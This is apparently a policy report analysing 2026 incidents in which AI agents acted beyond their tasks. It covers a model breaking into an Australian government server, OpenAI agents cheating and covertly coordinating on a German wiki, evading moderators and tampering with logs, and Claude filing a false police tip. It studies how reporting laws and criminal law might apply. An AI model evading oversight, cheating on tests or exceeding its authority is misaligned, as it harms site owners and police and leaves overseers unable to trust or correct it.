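PM&C led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for technical cyber defence. Some of the reviewers were therefore assessing their own organisations. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. On the same day the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections".

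PM&C has since published the report, which is less flattering. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, or how new, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. PM&C wants the technical agencies and the Coordinator to share information faster, so that ministers hear sooner about incidents of public importance.

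The Signals Directorate grades incidents by how much damage they do and how important the victim is. This breach would get a low grade on any such scale because it affected a statistics website, no patient records were taken, and staff could repair the flaw. It was important because an American company's model had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, which a scale based on damage does not account for.

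However, novelty does not fully explain the delay. If a criminal had written to the same inbox to say that he had run commands on the server and left a file there, staff might also have begun by testing the flaw and lost the same few days. The government could avoid this with a simple rule that any credible report of an outsider running commands on a government server goes to the Coordinator the same day. Nobody would first have to decide whether the outsider was a gang or an AI model acting autonomously. The rule would also suit the unsettled period in a case like Hugging Face's.

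PM&C also concluded that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, not just cyber attacks, and that the agencies in charge of each should reassess their plans. Under the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, each type of hazard has a lead minister and a lead agency, so different officials take charge of a pandemic and a cyber attack. An appendix to the report lists these responsibilities.

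This keeps the existing lead agencies in place, which helps when the cause is unknown. If an agent cuts off a city's electricity, energy officials can start restoring it without waiting to learn whether a person was responsible. But organising a response by type of damage can hide a common cause. OpenAI's models reached health statistics in one place and crime statistics in another, under the federal government and two states. Each agency saw only its own small problem until OpenAI, which held the records of all the agents, showed that the problems were connected. Someone in government needs to be responsible for asking a developer which systems its agents reached, because lead agencies for floods or fuel shortages are unlikely to think of it.

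### Moving the duty to report

Australian law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, in some cases within 12 hours, and many organisations to report data breaches likely to cause serious harm. These duties generally fall on the organisation that suffers the incident. They could not have helped here because Services Australia did not know about the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email.

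The third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This would shift the duty to the developer. California and the EU already impose reporting duties on large developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia.

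If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it did. A law could also name an office to receive such reports, so that the next one does not go to a public tip-off inbox. But the longest part of the delay came before OpenAI found the intrusion, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened it. Such a deadline never starts if a company does not check its records, so the government would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, including those still in training.

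"Misaligned behaviour" is a useful trigger for reporting because a developer can often recognise it from an agent's own records, before anyone knows whether an outsider has been harmed. But it is also very broad, because models in training constantly do unintended things, most of which never leave the company's computers. A regulator that received every example would have trouble finding the few that mattered. A narrower duty, triggered when an agent gains or attempts to gain unauthorised access to someone else's system, would have covered both the intrusion into the Medicare portal and the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

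The fourth recommendation is meant to encourage companies to report incidents, including near misses. It suggests protections like the "limited use" rules in Australia's existing cyber law. Under those rules, a company can tell the Coordinator or the Signals Directorate about an incident, and regulators generally cannot use what it volunteers to build a civil case against it. This aim is in tension with the eighth recommendation, which proposes new criminal penalties. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what it called "billions" of training and test runs, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on such reviews. A company might search less thoroughly if whatever it found could become evidence against it. The government could reduce this problem by making prompt disclosure count heavily in a company's favour, but it would have to decide this before creating the offence.

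### Why the existing offences fit poorly

The most relevant offence is in section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code. A person commits it by intentionally causing access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. New South Wales and Victoria have very similar offences.

A prosecutor would have little trouble establishing some parts of this offence. The law applies to companies as well as people, and it covers conduct abroad that has results in Australia. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff started the agent. The company would probably be liable if causation were the only test.

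Intent and knowledge are harder to prove. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI's staff asked for a figure about skin medicines. They could have expected the agent to visit government websites, but on the public evidence they neither wanted it to break into one nor knew that it would. They found out in August, and learning about an intrusion afterwards does not make a person guilty of it. A related offence, which might be relevant to the files that the agent wrote, covers people who modify data and are reckless about damaging it, but they must also know that the modification is unauthorised.

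Under an unusual rule in the Code, a company can be at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaches of the law, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The prosecutor would not need to find a guilty director. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents in a hacking test reaching the internet without permission, and a prosecutor could argue that by carrying on after this warning the company tolerated break-ins. That argument would probably fail, because the warning concerned a different test and tolerating poor containment falls well short of authorising a crime. Prosecutors have seldom used the rule, and no Australian court appears to have applied it to an AI agent.

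The term "restricted data" would also be hard to apply at some of the other agencies, because it covers only data that an access control system protects. The Medicare server probably qualifies, since the agent had to exploit a flaw to read its internal files. The New South Wales crime map supplied its credentials to browsers, so a defence lawyer could argue that none of its data was restricted. In Victoria, somebody had left the key exposed, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible. The agent may have tried hardest to get past a barrier at the Institute of Health and Welfare, where it failed.

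A finding of autonomy therefore almost disposes of the case under current Australian law, as it does under the CFAA.

### How a failure-to-prevent offence would work

Under the eighth recommendation, officials would consider two changes, and the government could adopt either or both. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would punish companies that flagrantly ignored the new safety rules. The other is a separate offence for a company responsible for developing an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct", if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has such a law.

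A prosecutor would have to prove who developed the model, what the model did and what precautions were missing, but not that anyone intended the harm or knew about it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, explained the aim with a comparison to guns, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia already has an offence that works this way. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company commits a crime if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit. The prosecutor does not have to show that the company knew, but the company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament passed the law because large companies could keep their senior managers ignorant of what local agents were doing. A developer whose staff do not read what its AI agents are doing is in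 a somewhat similar position.

The comparison does not extend to the underlying wrong, because bribery is already a crime that a person commits, and a model cannot commit a crime. Legislators would therefore have to define "harmful conduct". They could define it as anything that would be an offence if a person had done it with intent, which would include the Medicare intrusion but exclude a model merely giving bad advice. Without a limit of this kind, the offence could cover almost any damage involving a model.

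They would also have to decide what steps are reasonable, and who has to prove that a company took them. After the breach, OpenAI restricted its models' access to the live internet and expanded its monitoring. A prosecutor would say that it could have done both before June. OpenAI could reply that a model learning to do research on the web needs access to it, and that precautions always look obvious afterwards. A published standard for what a developer must do before it lets an experimental model online would make it much easier to decide what is reasonable and give companies fair warning.

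As worded, the proposal applies to the company that developed the model, which in the Medicare case was also running it. If another business downloaded an open-weight model and carelessly ran it as an agent, the developer could be charged over an agent it could not monitor or stop, while the business running it might not be charged. Parliament could fix this by extending the offence to whoever runs the agent and judging each company on what it could control.

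Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The proposed offence would not achieve this because it would apply to the company, which cannot be imprisoned. Parliament would have to write a separate duty to make executives liable.

It also would not punish OpenAI's handling of the disclosure, which angered the government most. The Rapid Review criticised how late the disclosure was and the method OpenAI used. Only a reporting law would cover failing to report an intrusion, which is a different wrong from failing to prevent one. Neither law would apply to the events of June 2026 unless Parliament made it retrospective, which legislatures rarely do with crimes. When reporters asked Albanese whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws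 had they been in force, he again did not answer directly.

### Is the response out of proportion?

Albanese said in November that the direct implications of the incident were "minor". The agent took no patient records, and the website exists to publish statistics. Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", which reflects badly on the server's security as well as on OpenAI. Yet the government now plans a regulator that can impose large penalties, and it may create a new crime. A sceptic could fairly say that ministers are using a small embarrassment, partly of their own making, to gain powers they already wanted. Novaknown noted on the day of the announcement that the rhetoric went further than the established facts. For the next two months the public could not properly test the government's case, because ministers announced their plans but withheld the report behind them.

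The harm was small partly because of luck. The agent ran commands on a government server to look for a statistic. An agent that behaved similarly while looking for other information might have run commands on a hospital's server. By early October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents, so the Australian case was not isolated. Governments often regulate after near misses, as they do in aviation, because waiting for a serious accident is worse.

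This reply is convincing for the reporting duty. The silence was the clearest failure in the case, a duty to report would burden developers little, and the companies say they would accept one. The reply is less convincing for the criminal offence. The Code already defines criminal negligence as conduct that falls so far short of reasonable care that it deserves criminal punishment. Failing to take "reasonable steps" sounds like a much lower standard, closer to the ordinary carelessness for which people usually pay compensation. If Parliament wants a new crime, it would do better to use the Code's higher standard and leave lesser failures to the regulator.

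### The regulator and the 2027 bill

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations call for officials to consider reporting rules but set no rule or start date. In early December the regulator did not yet exist, and the government plans to introduce the bill to Parliament in 2027.

Under the outline announced on 10 November, developers would have to manage serious risks from their models, publish their safety and security frameworks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government rapidly of incidents. They would also have to maintain security controls at every stage of development. This last duty matters most for a case like this one, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was never meant for release, and a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. The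 new regulator would enforce these duties, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this work would come from. An inspector checking a company's finding of autonomy must be able to read an agent's records and recognise what is missing from them, and the AI companies are trying to hire people with the same skills.

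## The German wiki takeover and the duty to report

Australia is still deciding what AI developers will have to report, but the European Union and California already have reporting laws. An incident that became public in September 2026 shows how hard those laws can be to apply. For several weeks in the spring, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki about programming, to pass messages to each other. Anyone can edit the wiki's pages, but very few people still did by 2026.

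### How the agents used the site

OpenAI had given the agents research questions to answer on the web, apparently with a time limit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, concludes from the messages that the agents were leaving each other answers so that others could finish in time. OpenAI's restriction was meant to let the agents read websites but not change them. It failed on DseWiki because the wiki's old software accepts edits through the kind of request that browsers normally use only to read a page.

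The agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting links on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam. Posting increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and by 19 June the agents had noticed this and were making backup pages with names that began with "ZZZ". CPO Magazine reports that they made these pages faster than the moderator could delete them. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

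The agents were on DseWiki for just under six weeks, or almost two months counting from the first test edits elsewhere. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. Another figure, about 18,000 posts, may include other sites, since The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* describes those posts as "principally" on DseWiki. The agents gave themselves 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

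Besides test answers, the agents shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity from people. Some also discussed attacking the wiki itself and impersonating its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed.

### Who worked out where the posts came from

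A moderator who finds thousands of strange posts on a website that anyone is allowed to edit has no obvious crime to report. German law makes it an offence to alter other people's data unlawfully, but only if someone does it intentionally. Prosecutors in the United States and Australia face the same obstacle.

The moderator did have some clues. About half of the agents' names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a connection with OpenAI, though anyone can type such a name. The wiki's public logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a compute provider that OpenAI sometimes uses but that has many other customers. Neither clue identified OpenAI, but Microsoft knows which customer is using which of its machines, so a complaint to Microsoft might have reached OpenAI while the agents were still posting.

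Outside researchers found the posts in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and several colleagues had been searching the internet for unauthorised agents since the Hugging Face breach. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which website software would accept edits in this unusual way, and its list included early wikis. On DseWiki they found posts made faster than people could write them, about technical questions like those AI companies set in tests. The logs also recorded visits from people who appeared to be OpenAI employees, which is better evidence than a user name.

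The researchers could not tell from the wiki's logs what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, or whether the agents were being trained or tested, because only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and the records of their reasoning.

Reuters published the researchers' findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, 95 days after the moderator's first clean-up. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

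Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. Somebody there may have known in June. Nolan reports that the posting stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers took this to mean that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI had also told Congress on 31 August, in a footnote, about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, quotes the footnote in a letter and complains that it described none of these activities.

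Within days, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted 18 sites besides DseWiki that the agents had used between May and July.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025.

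The Act defines a serious incident by its results, and *Article 3* (European Commission) lists them. Article 55 does not set a number of days for reporting an incident. The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply, and OpenAI has signed all of it. The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

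| Result | In the Act's definition of a serious incident? | Deadline in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| A death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

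The first report has to cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the company's response. A company that does not yet know something can say so. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a form for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

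Nothing in the table depends on whether a person directed the model. If criminals used a model to shut down a power station, the model's developer would have to report that too. Under the code, a company must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. A report can therefore be due during the unsettled period, long before anybody is ready to make a finding of autonomy.

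### Did the wiki takeover do enough harm?

The wiki case is hard to fit into any row of the table. Nobody died, and a dormant programming site is not critical infrastructure. The rows most likely to apply are serious harm to property and a serious cybersecurity breach.

OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the takeover as harm to property. But an AI wrote part of the entry and dated the events to 2024. The site was unavailable when SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) described the case, although the owner may have taken it offline. Even if a wiki's pages count as property, the harm was probably not serious, because a moderator can delete junk posts.

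The case for a cybersecurity breach is a little stronger. The agents tried to tamper with the site, and they got round a restriction that OpenAI had placed on them. Whether the breach was "serious" depends partly on whether to count only the damage to DseWiki or also the failure of OpenAI's controls. The code does not specify which, but its two examples, cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, suggest that a serious breach is something graver than unwanted posts.

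OpenAI said it had treated the case as misalignment and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replies that OpenAI had signed a standard, the EU code, but concedes that the wiki takeover doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

The code also does not require companies to report near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to them. A model could therefore evade its developer's controls many times without the AI Office hearing about it, if it did no serious harm.

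The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent the AI Office a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting.

The date OpenAI learned of the takeover would matter if a deadline applied. If the takeover counted as serious harm to property, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it. A report filed on 7 September would then have been late if OpenAI had learned of the takeover before 23 August. If the staff who apparently visited the wiki in June already understood what they were looking at, the deadline would have passed in early July. To settle this, the Commission would have to find out who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

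### Does the law cover a model that was never on sale?

The Act has a second possible gap. According to Recital 97, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, the duties for general-purpose models begin once a company places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Much of the trouble in 2026 came from models at this stage.

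In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He relies on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. He wants the Commission to explain how companies should report such incidents. He contrasts the Act with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

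Küsters is probably right about the research model that did most of the damage. But the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. If it was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents that the model caused, even indirectly. Turning off some of the safeguards for the test would not exempt OpenAI, because the code treats different versions of a model as the same model and expressly includes advanced versions with few or no safety measures.

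There are also arguments for covering the research model:

- Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.
- It describes the research exemption as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research and development, so a company that also used an unreleased model for its everyday work might lose the exemption.
- European Commission's *Recital 115* says a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident.
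- The code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

These passages suggest that the drafters did not want developers to stay silent about laboratory accidents. But recitals help courts interpret a law and cannot override its articles, and a voluntary code cannot extend a legal duty. The mention of development could also refer to work a company does on a model after putting it on the market. Based on the wording of the articles, the stronger argument is that a company with a dangerous model it has never released does not have to report.

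Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that the system complies with the Act. Setting a model research questions during training or an internal test hardly fits that definition, even though OpenAI had deliberately let the wiki agents use the live web. In any case, OpenAI has not said which model used the wiki or whether it was on sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption matters.

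The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but only for a separate duty that covers high-risk AI systems. The draft expressly excludes reports under Article 55. A page or two of guidance on unreleased models would be more useful than further debate about the recitals.

OpenAI did not rely on the gap in July. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their agents' intrusions before the public heard (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI must therefore have told them by 21 July. It had discovered the attack on 19 July, and the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The officials called this a bilateral contact and had not yet decided whether to follow it up formally. The contact seems to have been as much a courtesy as compliance, and a company under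 more pressure might not make it.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office gained strong powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models to test them, and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

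The power to demand information would help verify a finding of autonomy. Casar wrote to OpenAI in August asking for the prompt and scoring incentives its models received in the Hugging Face test. OpenAI's reply did not include them, and Casar could do little except write again. If the Act covers the test, the AI Office could demand the same material and fine OpenAI for withholding it.

The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 more to monitor AI companies and had opened a whistleblower channel. The research group Pour Demain still considers the planned numbers inadequate and recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models,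 according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

After the wiki takeover, Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, told Benton (*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026) that the Office should get access to models and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". His co-chair, Michael McNamara, thought the Act already gave the Commission enough power but wanted more staff for the Office. When the Commission confirmed OpenAI's report, it announced no enforcement step, though a spokesperson said it remained in close contact with the company.

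The code directs companies to report to officials, but not to inform the people whose systems their models have entered. The moderator of DseWiki could have gone on deleting pages while OpenAI and the Commission exchanged documents about them. Under the code, companies should also recommend what officials do next, so a developer could use its report to ask the AI Office to warn people the developer cannot reach.

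### What the American state laws require

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report such incidents. Three states have passed laws of their own: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that they define the term identically. It has four categories:

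- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, far less than 3 percent of a large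 developer's turnover. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena applied the four categories to the Hugging Face breach in July. The first three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. These laws define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. That left only the deception category, which applies only if the breach satisfies every part of it.

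The first part is whether the models deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought they might have, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is now stronger. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood found in August that agents had tried to tamper with logs. Casar adds that no agent alerted a human. OpenAI could still say that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which is not quite the same as subverting the company's "controls or monitoring".

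The category also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. That exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and fell far short of mass casualties. But California's law defines catastrophic risk partly by how the harm comes about. The causes it lists include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had just done both. A regulator could fairly argue that the breach made a much worse one look more likely. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one technology company is little evidence of whether its agents could do a billion dollars of damage.

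The wiki takeover is a weaker case. The agents tried to avoid the people removing their posts, but it is hard to call sharing test answers a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

The state laws are better than the EU Act in that they apply whether or not a model is on sale. California's report form must record whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, which would make no sense if the law covered only products.

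They are worse when the cause is unclear. An EU report can begin with a suspicion that a model was involved in some harm. To know that an incident falls into the deception category, a developer must first read the agent's records, decide that the agent was deceiving it, and judge what this implies about a future disaster. Those judgments come close to a finding of autonomy. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law should not require a company to have it before filing one.

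### What a state office can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services usually coordinates the response to fires, floods and earthquakes. A developer only has to send it the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The office can pass this on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law does not authorize it to inspect the model or order the developer to stop a run.

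Arnold and Llerena write that after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, officials would need to know how secure the test environment was, what the prompts and incentives were, how long the developer took to notice, and whether any of the harm was continuing. A short description is unlikely to answer these questions. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate and to write detailed rules about what a report must contain.

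They also worry about who receives the information. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what developers tell them about the internal use of their models, even though a federal agency might be the only body with the expertise to understand it. The EU can share confidential reports with other governments that agree to protect them. So the AI Office might currently learn more about an American company's accident than US federal officials do. Nolan reports that the wiki case led Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, to ask whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

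A state office could still help during the unsettled period just by comparing reports. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each told the same office what they knew in July, it could have put them in touch. The office would need reports from both victims and developers before either understood the whole incident.

### Should developers report whatever is unexpected?

Triggers based on harm are fairly easy to apply, because a death or a power cut is hard to miss, and they keep the number of reports down. But an event that kills people or costs a billion dollars will be in the news anyway, so a report may add little beyond the developer's own explanation. Officials are least likely to hear about incidents that did no visible damage, and some of these are warnings.

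Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's proposal is narrower. In September 2026 it asked Congress to require developers to give written notice when a model bypasses security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

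| What triggers a report | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| One of the harms in the EU code | Probably, if the Act covers the models involved | Doubtful |
| A critical safety incident under the state laws | Unclear | Probably not |
| Unexpected behaviour, a dangerous ability or a safety failure, as Arnold and Llerena propose | Yes | Yes |
| A model circumventing security controls, as OpenAI proposes | Yes | Probably, because the agents were meant only to read |

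The term "unexpected" is weak because it depends on what the company expected. Arnold and Llerena themselves mention METR's earlier finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. OpenAI could have said that it was not surprised to find agents cheating on DseWiki. A careless company that assumed its models would misbehave and did little about it might have less to report than a careful one.

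A fixed rule would help. Developers could report every case in which an agent changes, or tries to change, an outside system without permission from its task, even if nobody was surprised. This would cover DseWiki without an argument about whether editing an open wiki is hacking. The broader test could then apply to events inside the company, where much judgement is unavoidable.

The obvious objection, as with the Australian proposal, is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Developers would also have to fill out forms when they could be making repairs, possibly while an agent was still running.

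The number of incidents that reach outsiders looks manageable. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by early October, and an office with 40 safety specialists can read that many short notices. Similar events can also share a report, as the EU code already allows, so the 18,000 wiki posts would have needed one notice, and perhaps a second when the other sites were discovered.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A company in the middle of an emergency could send a brief notice and add the details once the danger had passed. Less urgent events could go into a periodic summary, and regulators could stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. Reports could also be anonymous or combined, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not get a worse reputation than one that never looks. Anonymity would suit summaries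 of events inside a company, but it would be a mistake for an intrusion, because the victim needs to know whom to call.

More reports would not have exposed the wiki takeover sooner if OpenAI had failed to notice it. The EU code partly addresses this by telling companies to check news reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and to give outsiders a way to report them. California's law also requires a way for the public to report incidents. DseWiki's moderator had evidence of the takeover on 2 June, three months before the public heard of it, but to report it would have had to guess that the spam came from an AI agent and know that there was an office that took such complaints.

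## Anthropic's false police tip and investigations by developers

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Unlike the moderator of DseWiki, who could see the junk posts arriving, the police noticed nothing until Anthropic told them about the tip 81 days later. Only Anthropic had records showing why the model had written it.

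### How the tip reached the police

Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude visited randomly chosen web pages, made up a task for each one and carried it out. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, Claude was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open cases. It filled in the tip form, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

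Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not banned submitting forms. A ban on all submissions would have been safer, though not foolproof. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes a related test in which Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page.

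The tip entered the department's records for a real case, but the notification email went to a spam folder and nobody read it. Officials did not explain why, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). If detectives had read the email, they might have wasted time looking for a witness who did not exist. The tip could also have complicated a trial, because American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that helps their case, and a defence lawyer could have used an anonymous sighting to suggest that the police had ignored another suspect.

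Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and ended the test that day. It then waited more than a week to tell the police, who say they were told on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". A short message giving the time of the submission would have let the police find and discard the tip on 28 September, without waiting for the review. In July, Anthropic had taken only three days, including a weekend, to notify organisations whose systems its models had entered.

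The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that nothing similar affects the city's systems without the city knowing. For ten weeks nobody had checked what the agent was sending to strangers' websites. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the complaint about detection is more serious than the complaint about reporting.

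A person who wrote the same tip might have committed a crime. Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. But no Anthropic employee appears to have known about the tip when Claude sent it, so the police had evidence of an offence but no suspect. The police do not appear to have opened a criminal investigation. They met Anthropic's representatives and asked for better safeguards, which seems the right response if Anthropic's account is true.

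### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic found the tip during a search it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic first looked at 141,006 runs of hacking tests. By 24 July, it had found the three intrusions it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

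- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
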